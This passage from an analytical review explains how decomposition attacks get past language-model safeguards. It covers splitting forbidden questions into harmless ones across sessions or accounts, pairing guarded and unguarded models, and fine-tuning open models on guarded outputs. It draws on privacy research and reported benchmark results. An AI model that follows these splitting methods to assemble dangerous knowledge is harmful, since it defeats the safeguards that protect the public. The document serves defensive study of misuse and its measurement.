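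Glukhov and colleagues discuss "global" censorship, which uses several sources of information, such as the user's inputs together with the model's outputs. They say their result on disguised outputs would not apply to it, but that it would remain vulnerable to mosaic prompts. In the 2024 version they add that spreading the pieces over separate contexts, accounts or publicly available models makes it impossible to track them all together. This claim is persuasive when the pieces go to unrelated companies, or to accounts that nobody can connect. It is too strong when one company stores all the sessions, as it usually can for a single account. A monitor with the speculator's full history has all three answers, and the paper gives no reason why it could not combine them.

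The same authors acknowledge other limits. They call it a strong assumption that an attacker knows the structure and which permitted questions will produce the pieces, and they say the practical risk has to be assessed case by case. They did not examine safeguards that read a model's internal activity, though they doubt that these could offer guarantees. In the 2024 version they add that they focus on the worst case, and that demanding a filter whose every decision can be verified may be "overly conservative", since attackers may never find the rare strings that defeat a filter. They don't say the same of mosaic prompts, which they think attackers could use reliably, and they leave defences against attackers with limited abilities to future work.

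They also say it is unclear whether people working on AI safety want guarantees at all, and much of the disagreement about the argument's importance depends on this question. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), a lawyer's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that choosing between them takes case-by-case judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor still see some use in training models to refuse. A per-query filter forces an attacker to work out how the task splits into pieces, ask for them and assemble them correctly, and someone without the knowledge or patience for that may stop at the first refusal.

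## Measuring what a series of harmless answers reveals

If judging each answer alone can't protect a secret, a provider needs to measure what several answers reveal together. Database designers faced this problem in the 1970s. A census office or a hospital may want to publish totals and averages for groups of people while keeping each person's record confidential, but every total reveals a little about the records used to compute it.

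### Subtracting one total from another

*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that refusing questions about very small groups, the obvious safeguard, gives little protection. Its example is an invented university college with 12 employees, whose database reports the total salary of any group of two to ten members. Without the upper limit, anyone could find one person's salary by subtracting the total for everybody else from the total for everybody.

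An employee called Dodd is the only female computer science professor, so the database refuses questions about that group. Its rule does allow it to report that the five women in the college earn $90,000 in total and that the four who aren't computer science professors earn $75,000. Dodd must therefore earn the difference, $15,000.

This trick needs a description that fits only Dodd. Denning and colleagues also found a method that needs no advance knowledge of anyone. The questioner picks a group of suitable size, such as the men, and asks for the men's total and the women's total, which add up to $194,000. The questioner then asks for the total for everyone who is a man or a female computer science professor ($119,000), and for everyone who is a woman or a female computer science professor ($90,000). Together, these two totals count Dodd twice and everyone else once, so subtracting $194,000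 from their sum leaves Dodd's salary, $15,000.

Denning and colleagues called such a group a tracker. They found that almost every database has one and that it is almost always easy to find. They concluded that severe limits on group size would make a database useless for statistics without securing its records.

*Secure Databases* (1979), from the same journal issue, blamed access controls that did not account for "a history of information already given out". Chatbot filters that check each query separately have the same defect.

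Removing names from records fails for a similar reason. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, recount how someone identified the medical records of a governor of Massachusetts by matching "anonymized" hospital data with the public voter register. Others used reviews on the Internet Movie Database to identify people in film ratings that Netflix had published without names. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, studied organisations that each anonymise their own data about overlapping groups of people. Even a simple combination of these releases could breach privacy, although each organisation had followed an accepted method.

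A database could instead keep a record of past questions and refuse any that would complete a subtraction. Dwork argues in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that this doesn't work well, because a refusal can itself reveal something and checking the history can take more computing than is feasible. Dwork and Roth add that if the language for asking questions is rich enough, there may be no procedure for deciding whether two questions amount to a subtraction. A chatbot accepts questions in ordinary English, so a perfect check of its history is probably infeasible too, although an imperfect one might still catch many attacks.

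### A budget for privacy

Another approach is to add a little random error to every answer, but the error has to grow with the number of questions. *Why Privacy Needs Composition* gives the example of an employer who repeatedly asks an insurance company the same question and averages the replies until the errors cancel out. Asking different questions can also defeat the protection. Dwork describes a proof about databases that hold one yes-or-no secret per person. If a database of a million people always reports counts to within about 2,500, an attacker who can ask for every possible count can reconstruct more than 99% of the secrets. Overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy, whatever the method of protection. Dwork and Roth call this general principle the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery.

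Differential privacy turns this principle into a limit that a database can enforce. Let K be a program that answers questions with some randomness, and let D and D′ be two databases that differ only in one person's record. K is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

With ε = 0.1, including Dodd's record makes any given output at most about 10.5% more likely than leaving it out. Someone could draw the same inferences from the output almost as easily if Dodd had never been in the database. This holds whatever else they know, so matching the output with a voter register doesn't help.

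The losses also add up, so two programs with limits of 0.1 and 0.2 have a combined limit of at most 0.3. Lecture slides from OpenDP, an open-source privacy project, treat the total as a budget. The database subtracts each answer's loss from the budget and stops answering when it runs out, so a budget of 1 spread evenly over 100 questions allows 0.01 for each. A refusal reveals nothing about the records, because it depends only on how much of the budget the questioner has used. According to *Differential Privacy* (2024), Apple, Meta, Google and LinkedIn have adopted the method, and the U.S. government used it for its 2020 census.

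Chatbots don't fit this definition neatly because the knowledge a provider wants to withhold is seldom one person's record. It may be a technique that the model pieced together from thousands of documents, and leaving out any one of them would hardly change the model's answers. The provider can still add up leakage over all the queries, but needs a different way to measure it.

### Forbidden outputs and forbidden inferences

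In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) suggest measuring how much an attacker's confidence rises. The team, which includes most of the people who wrote the 2023 mosaic paper, first distinguishes two kinds of attacker.

A security adversary, such as anyone using a jailbreak, tries to make the model produce a forbidden output. The adversary scores 1 if the reply is in the forbidden set and 0 otherwise. The model is secure if no request scores 1.

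An inferential adversary tries to become more certain of a forbidden answer, whether or not any reply contains it. The speculator is one, and the chatbot's three answers all score 0 under the security standard.

To score an inferential adversary, Glukhov and colleagues compare the attacker's belief in the correct forbidden answer before and after the questions. They define impermissible information leakage as

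leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. The speculator begins with four equally likely towns, so p_before is 0.25.

| Answers so far | Towns left | Belief in Dunley | Leakage in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Power | 3 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Power and port | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Power, port and welders | 1 | 1 | 2 |

After two answers, the belief has doubled from its starting value to 0.5, which gives 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits. After three, it has quadrupled from its starting value to 1, which gives 1 × log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the number needed to identify one of four towns.

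The logarithm measures how many times the belief has doubled. Glukhov and colleagues multiply it by the final belief because a large relative increase matters little if the final belief is still low. Suppose one attacker's belief in the right answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and another's from 0.001 to 0.009. Both beliefs have grown ninefold, so both logarithms are 3.17 bits. But the first attacker is now nearly sure of the right answer, while the second still thinks it very unlikely. After weighting, their scores are 2.85 bits and 0.03 bits.

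Dwork argued against measuring privacy loss by comparing people's beliefs before and after they consult a database. Somebody who wrongly thinks that everyone has two left feet will think differently about every person in the database after consulting it, yet nobody has lost any privacy. A useful database should change people's beliefs, so differential privacy compares the outputs with and without one person's record. Glukhov and colleagues also compare beliefs before and after, but they count only changes in belief about forbidden conclusions. This avoids the problem in Dwork's example, though a similar objection arises when they work out what honest users lose.

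### Capping the total

A model may word its replies differently each time, so a provider who wants a guarantee has to consider every reply the attacker might get. Glukhov and colleagues define expected leakage as the average over those replies. Unlike mutual information, a standard measure from information theory, expected leakage doesn't count answers that make the speculator confident about a wrong town, since the provider has no reason to prevent them.

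They then define a condition called (k, ε)-information censorship. A safeguard meets it if the expected leakage stays at or below ε for any k questions and for every attacker in a specified collection of starting beliefs. Checking this directly would mean testing every possible set of k questions. The paper therefore starts from a safeguard that caps a single query at ε, and derives a limit for the whole series:

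leakage over k queries ≤ kε + D₂ + D₃ + … + D_k

Each term D_j measures how much reply j depends on the earlier replies once the forbidden answer is fixed. If the forbidden answer alone determines every reply, all these terms are zero and the limit is kε.

The terms matter when only a combination of answers reveals the secret. Suppose the four towns are in four different counties and the speculator begins with no idea where the company's training centre is. In one session, the chatbot says the factory will be in the same county as the training centre. In another, it says the training centre is in Dunley's county. Either answer alone leaves all four towns equally likely, so it leaks nothing and would be allowed under a cap of zero on each answer. Together, the two answers identify Dunley and leak 2 bits.

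The cap also has to hold for the starting beliefs of attackers who have already collected most of the pieces, in this conversation or somewhere else. The answer about welders leaks 0.14 bits to someone who has asked nothing else, but it leaks 1 bit to a speculator who already has the answers about power and the port, because it raises their belief in Dunley from 0.5 to 1. If the provider considered only newcomers, each of the three answers would pass a cap of 0.14 bits, and the provider would put the total leak at no more than 0.42 bits when the real total is 2.

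Suppose the provider manages all this, with a cap of 0.01 bits per query and no dependence between answers. After 200 queries, the limit on the total leak is 2 bits, which is the entire factory secret. Those 200 questions may not reveal the site, since most questions leak far less than the cap, but the guarantee no longer rules it out.

The k in the formula counts all of an attacker's queries, whichever accounts they come from. If the provider allows 200 queries per account and the speculator opens ten accounts, k is 2,000 and the limit rises to 20 bits, ten times what the secret contains. To limit the total leakage from 2,000 queries to half a bit, the provider would have to cap the leakage from each query at 0.00025 bits. Privacy budgets have the same weakness if one person can draw on several.

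Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments suggest that some attackers use far more queries than the minimum needed for a given leak. Attacks that kept rephrasing a request without learning from the replies needed many more queries than adaptive attacks, and how many they needed hardly depended on how much each reply leaked. A limit on total leakage has to be set for the most efficient attacker, so it will be stricter than needed to stop most attackers.

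### What honest users lose

Glukhov and colleagues describe one safeguard that would satisfy a per-query cap on leakage. It returns the model's real answer with probability t and an empty reply otherwise, where t is the cap divided by the largest expected leakage from any single question. If that largest leakage is 1 bit and the cap is 0.01 bits, the chatbot answers one question in a hundred.

A speculator who asks about welders can keep asking until the chatbot answers, which takes about 100 attempts on average, and each attempt counts towards k. A welder who asks the same question gets an empty reply 99 times out of 100. By the paper's calculation, if empty replies are worth nothing to honest users, the chatbot keeps a fraction t of its usefulness to them wherever the provider applies the safeguard.

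A cleverer safeguard might do better, so the paper also proves a limit that applies to every safeguard with the same cap. It treats honest users as people who want to learn the answer to some question of their own. What they can learn from one exchange is at most the sum of three quantities:

- the cap ε;
- the uncertainty that would remain about the user's question if somebody already knew the forbidden answer;
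- whatever the reply does to make an attacker more confident of permitted conclusions.

The provider has to apply this for every forbidden question and every attacker belief in the collection, and the smallest total sets the limit.

The cap hardly affects a supplier who asks which grade of steel the factory will buy, because knowing the factory's secret location wouldn't answer that question. A welder who wants to know where to look for a house is asking for the secret itself, so the welder can learn no more than the cap allows, apart from conclusions that the provider doesn't mind anyone reaching. Many users fall between these two. A nurse studying how a disease spreads wants some of the knowledge that an attacker wants, and the more their needs overlap, the less a strict cap allows the nurse to learn.

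This is a more precise version of the complaint that filters which refuse more of the pieces also refuse more honest work. It doesn't show how much a real provider would lose, because that depends on ε, the list of forbidden questions, and how close honest questions are to the forbidden ones. Nobody has measured these for a real service.

### Measuring it on real models

The leakage score is easier to use as a test than as a guarantee. Glukhov and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public collection that stands in for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They kept only the questions that would set off at least one of two safety filters if asked directly. This left 126 questions in biology, 283 in chemistry and 335 in cybersecurity.

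Each attack paired a small model, working for the attacker, with a much larger guarded model. The small model gave a probability to each of the four answer options. It then wrote three simpler questions, sent each to the guarded model in a separate context, and extracted the useful part of each reply. After a second round of three questions at most, it used the extracted information to give the options new probabilities. The leakage score compares the probabilities it gave the correct option before and after the attack. The team skipped questions on which the small model already gave one option a probability of about 97%.

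The attacking models were Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo. Two of the four guarded models were the standard Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The other two had extra protection. DeRTa uses additional refusal training, and the other, a Llama model, had been put through "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from the model. Three filter programs screened the requests, and two of them also screened the replies. If any filter flagged a request or reply, the attacker received nothing.

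For comparison, the team adapted PAIR, an automated jailbreak in which one model keeps rewriting a forbidden request until another model answers it. PAIR had the same limit of six exchanges, and its leakage was measured in the same way. All the guarded models, including the two with extra protection, leaked more on average to decomposition than to PAIR. Decomposition also set off fewer filters and took less time, often because it needed fewer than six exchanges.

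Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) gave exact averages in an earlier version of the paper. That version covered only biology and chemistry and used a single filter for both requests and replies.

| Attacking model | Method | Biology leakage | Chemistry leakage | Flags per attack, biology / chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Decomposition | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Mistral-7B | PAIR | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
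| Llama-3.1-8B | Decomposition | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PAIR | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

The paper doesn't give the base of its logarithm, so comparisons between rows are more informative than the absolute values. Decomposition leaked between 1.5 and 2.4 times as much information as PAIR. Three of the four differences were statistically significant, but the one for Mistral-7B in chemistry could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32). With Llama-3.1-8B as the attacker, decomposition in biology set off the filter about three times per hundred attacks, so a provider that banned accounts after several warnings would rarely have noticed the attacks.

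The unlearned model's owners had tried to remove the knowledge itself. Its accuracy fell from 82% to 44% on the WMDP biology questions and from 56% to 30% on the cybersecurity questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Decomposition still worked about as well as before, which suggests that the attacker was collecting ordinary facts that the procedure had left in place. The procedure also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 82% to 76%. The team lacked the resources to tune the procedure, and a better version might have been more resistant to decomposition.

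Many attacks failed, mostly because the small model wrote poor questions. Sometimes it asked what a program would do without including the program, or repeated the original question instead of simplifying it. Some of the original questions ask for a single fact, such as a number, and probably can't be split into useful pieces. Glukhov and colleagues think such questions are more common in chemistry and that missing context is a bigger problem in cybersecurity, which may be why biology gave the highest scores.

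### How far the measure can be trusted

The multiple-choice format gives the attacker more help than a real task would. In one successful biology attack, the small model first assigned 84% probability to a wrong option and 10% to the right one. It then asked the guarded model what three of the listed options do, and became 98.5% sure of the right one. It took its questions from the four options. Someone with an open-ended goal has no such list, and working out what to ask may be the hardest part.

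The format also makes belief easy to measure, since the forbidden answer is a single letter. A working program or laboratory method can be written correctly in many ways, and no one can directly read off the probability that an attacker would produce one of them. The definition allows for a set of forbidden answers, but the experiment doesn't test that case. The questions are also only stand-ins for dangerous ones, since experts who reviewed WMDP didn't regard the answers as explicitly dangerous. The team relied on filters to decide which answers a cautious provider might forbid.

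Measuring how much an answer reveals is harder for a provider than for the experimenters, who could read the small model's probabilities directly. A provider can't see what a real attacker already believes, and an answer that is almost useless to a beginner can supply the one fact a specialist lacks. Differential privacy avoids this difficulty because its guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows, whereas information censorship protects only against attackers whose beliefs the provider thought to include.

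The tests are also dated. Glukhov and colleagues used freely downloadable models from 2024 with small public filters, not the commercial systems of 2026. Today's filters might catch more of the clumsy questions, but newer attacking models would probably write fewer of them. Glukhov and colleagues predicted that open models would get better at splitting up questions.

No chatbot company has publicly described a system that limits total leakage in this way. More recent research has measured leakage in bits on newer models, though for a narrower kind of secret. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them never to reveal it. All eight refused every direct request. The team then made harmless requests, such as for a list of numbers of the same length, and trained a small model to guess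 the secret from the replies.

A two-digit number has 6.64 bits of uncertainty, and the best attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced that to 0.54 bits. Attackers recovered every two-digit secret in the test set from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and 82% of four-digit secrets from Opus. Two of the eight models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, leaked no measurable information once the secret had four digits or more.

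Fairoze and colleagues think the cause is that a model told to hide a number avoids writing it. When a two-digit number almost never appears in hundreds of lists, its absence reveals that it is the hidden one. On Opus, stronger instructions to protect the number made it easier to recover, with the share of digits guessed correctly rising from 5%, no better than chance, under a short instruction to 64% under a long and emphatic one. The attack shows that a safeguard can approve every reply while the replies together reveal the secret, and that this still happens with models from 2026. It isn't quite a decomposition attack, because no reply contains a useful piece and the attacker needs to train a decoder beforehand.

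The team concludes that alignment training and output filters aren't enough, and that formal guarantees on what a model generates may be necessary. For a short number, a developer could train the model to write every possible value equally often. For secrets in ordinary language, nobody has a complete list of possible values. The factory's chatbot has only four towns to consider, so its developer could in principle train it to mention each equally often, whichever the company has chosen. But a truthful answer about 60 megawatts would still rule out Arden.

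## What a guarded model adds for an attacker who already has an unguarded one

The chatbot's answer was useful to the land speculator, who had no other way to learn how much power the factory would use. People who want dangerous technical knowledge often have another way to get it, because some developers publish the weights of their models, and anyone with suitable hardware can download these open-weight models and run them privately. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers can retrain such a model to stop it refusing, or remove the code that blocks harmful uses, far more easily than they could with a model that runs only on its owner's computers.

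An unguarded model will attempt a harmful task but is usually less capable than the best guarded models. If it can do the whole task alone, the attacker gains nothing by splitting the task and sending the pieces to a guarded model.

### Hard pieces and harmful pieces

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes how an attacker can split a task between the two models. Many harmful tasks combine difficult but harmless work with easy but harmful work. The attacker gives the difficult work to the guarded model and the harmful work to the unguarded one. The guarded model never receives a harmful request, so refusing every harmful request wouldn't stop the attack. The 2023 mosaic argument required the filter to permit every piece, but an attacker with an unguarded model only needs it to permit the pieces that the unguarded model can't handle.

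In their threat model, the attacker has a set of models. In each round, the attacker looks at all the prompts and replies so far, chooses a model and a prompt, and receives a reply. The attacker wins if a reply meets the harmful goal, and loses if none does within a fixed number of rounds.

Under these rules alone, a speculator who already knew that the site was Dunley could win by asking any chatbot to repeat the word. Jones and colleagues therefore require the attacker to be "bounded", meaning unable to produce the harmful result alone. They think this is realistic when the attack is automated, so that a person has to fix the strategy in advance and leave a program to run it, or when the models can do things that no human can. Their experiments mostly concern automation and measure what two models achieve when no skilled person steps in. A good programmer could have done some of the tasks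 unaided.

In the first experiment, the researchers chose how to split the task themselves. The goal was a useful program with a deliberate security flaw. A guarded model wrote an ordinary program, and an open model added the flaw. The test had 100 programming problems at an advanced university level, with three possible flaws for each. GPT-4 judged whether each finished program did its job and contained the flaw.

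Both baselines used a single model, which either tried the whole task in one request or did both halves of the split task. The split baseline shows whether splitting helps without a second model. The table gives the success rates for five open models, alone and with Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's most capable model in early 2024.

| Open model | Alone, one request | Alone, split task | With Claude 3 Opus |
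|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2% | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 17% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 16% | 31% |

Claude 3 Opus scored 0% alone because it nearly always refused. Llama 2 70B gained the most from the guarded model. The pair succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model alone exceeded about 3%. Mistral 7B could already do a quarter of the tasks, and the guarded model only doubled its success. Mixtral gained six percentage points. The two smallest Llama models gained little because they could hardly use the program once they had it. The guarded model seems to help most when the open model can use its answers but can't do the task without them.

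Some tasks have no obvious split, so in the second experiment the open model generated three harmless problems related to the harmful task, the guarded model solved them, and the open model used the solutions as examples. On 130 requests for hacking scripts, Mixtral succeeded 11% of the time alone and 22% with Claude 3 Opus. Mistral 7B rose from 2% to 6% at best. Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller guarded model that refused less consistently, reached 11% by doing every step itself.

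No security expert checked these programs. GPT-4 judged all 12,000 outputs in the first experiment, and Jones and colleagues admit that some of their team struggled to assess the code without AI help. A third experiment, on explicit images, avoids this weakness because the researchers labelled the images themselves without knowing which system had made each one. When the task was to depict people in unrealistic settings, each image model alone succeeded at most 2% of the time, and the two together succeeded 30% of the time.

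Jones and colleagues also made only a limited effort to jailbreak the guarded models, and they concede that better jailbreaks might beat combining guarded and unguarded models on some tasks. The models they tested are old, and some newer guarded models don't refuse the example tasks, so an attacker using those models would have no reason to split the tasks.

### Defining uplift

Success rates alone don't reveal how much the guarded model contributed. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, a paper they revised in 2026, define misuse uplift on a set of harmful tasks T as

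Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

Here r_attack is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the guarded model's help, and r_weak is the share the unguarded model completes when the attacker simply asks it. In the security-flaw experiment, the pair of Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus had the highest success rate, but its uplift was 25 points, compared with 41 for Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus.

Uplift can be large only if the unguarded model does badly alone. Brown and colleagues argue that most earlier safety tests are too easy to show it, because an attacker could solve them with a web search or an unguarded open model. Other tests use questions that guarded models don't refuse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, the question set that Glukhov and colleagues used to measure leakage. Splitting WMDP questions lowers accuracy when a model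 is willing to answer them directly. The leakage that Glukhov and colleagues measured may therefore not carry over to a commercial chatbot that answers the same questions.

### From 4,800 questions to 50

Brown and colleagues wanted questions that weak models get wrong, guarded models refuse, and a capable model could answer if it did not refuse. They first had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to be more harmful and more difficult, which produced 4,800 candidates.

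Three capable models that rarely refuse (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model) then answered each question. The team kept the 4,042 questions on which all three agreed and treated the shared answer as correct. Safety-trained Claude models refused 1,227 of these. The last filter kept only questions that weaker open models got wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 biology questions. The team also made 15 cybersecurity questions the same way. An appendix gives a larger starting total of 7,500 biology candidates over three rounds, but about 1% or fewer survived on either count.

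The last filter removed about 96% of the questions that the Claude models had refused. Lucky guesses account for some of these removals, since each question has four options and two correct answers in five runs were enough to remove it. Even so, for most of these questions, a weak open model could often supply the answer that the Claude models withheld. The 50 remaining questions show that questions with real uplift exist, but not how common they are among the things attackers want to know.

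Another weakness is that no expert confirmed the answer key, so if all three models made the same mistake on a question, that mistake would count as correct. But scores on the 50 questions correlate with scores on other difficult biology tests (a rank correlation of 0.94, against 0.11 for the WMDP biology questions), which suggests that they do measure ability in biology.

### What splitting gained on the 50 questions

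The attacker in the main experiment was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that scored close to random guessing on these questions. It split each question into pieces, sent them to a guarded model, and used the replies to choose an answer option. Brown and colleagues compared this attack with four jailbreaks, allowing each method twelve calls to the guarded model per question. They also tested a version with extra training for the decomposer.

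| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Decomposition | With trained decomposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
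| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% | 81.2% |

Splitting compared most favorably with jailbreaks against GPT-5, which refused almost every direct request. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, all four jailbreaks beat ordinary decomposition. The test had only 50 questions, so each is worth two percentage points and gaps of a few points mean little.

The GPT-5 row makes splitting look better than it was, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Random guessing would score 25%, more than any of the jailbreaks did. An attacker who splits the question can always have the unguarded model pick an option, so the score includes some lucky guesses. If the attacker with the best jailbreak had also guessed whenever GPT-5 refused, the score could have risen from 18.7% to as much as 39%. Splitting would still have scored higher, by about 6 points instead of 27.

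Uplift is the attack's score minus the unguarded model's score, not the guarded model's. With the unguarded score taken as 25%, decomposition with GPT-5 gave an uplift of about 20 points, or 26 with the trained decomposer. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about 40 points without any attack, because it answered most of the questions when asked directly. An attacker who can choose between providers will often do better by using a model that refuses less than by splitting questions for one that refuses more.

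GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the pieces and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 42%, so the assumption that filters permit the pieces held about half the time. The small model was evidently writing many questions that still looked harmful. Splitting a question into more pieces raised the attacker's accuracy. On the 15 cybersecurity questions, the guarded models refused less often before any splitting, and splitting helped the attacker less.

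### Whether better models supply better pieces

These results compare models of very different ability, but they don't show whether splitting becomes more dangerous as guarded models improve. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines that question with a theorem and two experiments.

Suppose an attacker asks k permitted questions in separate sessions and combines the answers. Let R be the chance that the combined result is forbidden. Let R* be the chance for the same attack against an ideal model, one that had learned the pattern of answers in its training data perfectly. Excess loss, written Δ, measures how far the real model falls short of the ideal one in predicting answers to permitted questions. It is zero for a perfect copy. If Δ is the same for every question, then

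|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ / 2)

The proof starts from the fact that excess loss equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the ideal model's answers and the real model's. Because the sessions are independent, the divergences add up to kΔ over k answers. Combining the answers can't increase this total, since the assembler has only the answers to work with. Pinsker's inequality then limits how much the probability of any outcome, including a forbidden result, can differ between the two models.

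With five questions and an excess loss of 0.01, the bound is √0.025, or about 0.16. If the attack would succeed against the ideal model 60% of the time, it succeeds against the real one between 44% and 76% of the time. If it would succeed against the ideal model only 10% of the time, its success rate against the real one could be zero under the theorem.

Both risks lie between 0 and 1, so the bound rules nothing out once kΔ reaches 2. For five questions, that means an excess loss of 0.4, which real models may well exceed. The loss is summed over the whole reply, so in a reply of 200 tokens (the word fragments in which models write), an excess of 0.002 per token is enough. Nobody can measure Δ for a commercial chatbot, because the ideal model it would be compared with doesn't exist.

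Under Liao and colleagues' theorem, a better model's risk moves closer to R*, which may be higher or lower than its present risk. They note that risk therefore doesn't have to rise as models improve. If the training data lacks the ingredients for a forbidden result, R* is low and a better model won't create the risk. The theorem is also harder to apply to models with refusal training, because refusing a permitted piece moves a model away from the pattern in its training data.

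The first experiment tested whether larger models are better at recovering instructions from scattered facts. Liao and colleagues took 100 harmless how-to instructions from WikiHow, broke them into separate facts, and mixed the facts into ordinary web text. They trained small models of five widths on this text. Wider models assigned a higher probability to the original instructions, which never appeared in full in the training text.

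A control used facts from 100 other articles. According to the paper's appendix, the control models took the same test as the others. In that case, their growing disadvantage at larger widths would show that having the relevant facts matters more as models get bigger. The main text instead describes a test on the other articles' instructions, which would make the gap harder to interpret. Either way, the models had only three layers, and the test measured the probability of a known text, which is very different from an attacker getting useful help from a chatbot.

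The second experiment used eight finished models and 600 harmful goals, 50 in each of twelve areas. An unguarded 14-billion-parameter Qwen model split every goal into five neutral questions and combined the answers. Only the model answering the questions changed. Four AI judges compared the results in pairs and chose the one they judged more helpful for the goal.

Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models tended to do better, as the team expected. GPT-5.2 also did well, although it gave more partial refusals than any other model. It refused only 1.8% of the questions outright, but on another 19.2% it declined part of the request and still supplied something useful. In the factory example, a partial refusal would be the chatbot declining to discuss the site but adding that plants of this kind usually need a deep-water port. DeepSeek's model refused 11.1% of the questions outright,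 and the assembler got less from it.

In the comparison of GPT-5.2 with Qwen3-32B, the largest Qwen model, all four judges agreed on only 20.5% of the goals, and their agreement was barely better than chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.066, where 1 is perfect agreement). The team also scored each result from 0 to 1 for how convincing and specific it was. Results averaged 0.98 when built on GPT-5.2's answers and 0.85 when built on those of Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model. Perhaps a model that small can supply most of what these goals need, or perhaps the judges rewarded text that only sounded useful.

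The experiment doesn't show how much the guarded models added, because Liao and colleagues didn't compare the results with what the unguarded Qwen model could do alone. Some of the goals, such as cheating in an exam, hardly need a leading model.

### Harmless answers as training material

In all these experiments, the attacker needs the guarded model for each new task. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tuned (further trained) unguarded open models on a guarded model's answers to harmless chemistry questions. The open models then gave better answers on eight tasks related to chemical weapons, with no further help from the guarded model.

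The paper measures the improvement as the share of a gap that the training closed:

(trained open model − original open model) / (guarded model − original open model)

Each term is a score on the harmful tasks, and the guarded model's score comes from a jailbroken copy. If the original open model scores 2, the jailbroken guarded model 4 and the trained open model 3, the training has closed half the gap. Training on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet closed 39% of the gap for Llama 3.3 70B and 25% for the smallest open model.

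Control experiments tested whether the guarded model was responsible for the improvement. Training the open models on chemistry textbooks, or on their own answers, helped little and sometimes made them worse. Harmless answers from sciences further from the target helped much less than those from closer ones.

Refusals reduced the gain. In a separate comparison, training on harmless answers closed 33.7% of the gap, while training on openly harmful ones closed 50.9%. But using a more capable guarded model made more difference than the refusals did. Harmless answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus brought Llama 71% of the way to the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. Tighter filters also had limited success. One heavily filtered system refused 99.92% of the team's original harmless questions, but the team obtained a similar improvement from other harmless material that the system still allowed.

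Kaunismaa and colleagues also used AI judges, but they tested the judging more thoroughly than Jones or Liao and their colleagues did. A common method, which counts technical keywords, caught only 10.5% of the mistakes they inserted into good answers. Their own method, which compares answers step by step, caught 50.9% and agreed with chemical weapons experts on 88% of pairs of answers. It still missed about half the mistakes, and one mistake can make a chemical procedure useless, so a higher score doesn't mean that anyone could carry out the procedure.

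Training an unguarded model on a guarded model's answers differs from the usual decomposition attack because the attacker doesn't assemble those answers into the forbidden one. But a per-query filter fails against both because each answer is harmless by itself. Banning the account afterwards doesn't remove the ability, because the attacker already has the trained model.

### How far behind the unguarded models are

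A sceptic could accept all these findings and still think an attacker doesn't need the guarded model, because they could use a search engine or a stronger open model instead.

Web search seems to be a poor substitute for AI on some tasks. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) cites a controlled study in which novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate on dual-use biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Nearly 90% of those with AI help reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. However, an unguarded model might have helped them just as much.

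A guarded model may add less when the attacker's open model is stronger. Brown and colleagues repeated their biology test with much larger open models in place of the 7-billion-parameter one. Qwen3-235B scored 73% both alone and with GPT-5's help, and 85% with Gemini 2.5's. Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% alone, 78% with GPT-5 and 88% with Gemini. Kimi K2 and Llama 3.1 405B gained more, but partly because they refused some questions when asked directly, which lowered their scores alone. An attacker could remove those refusals first.

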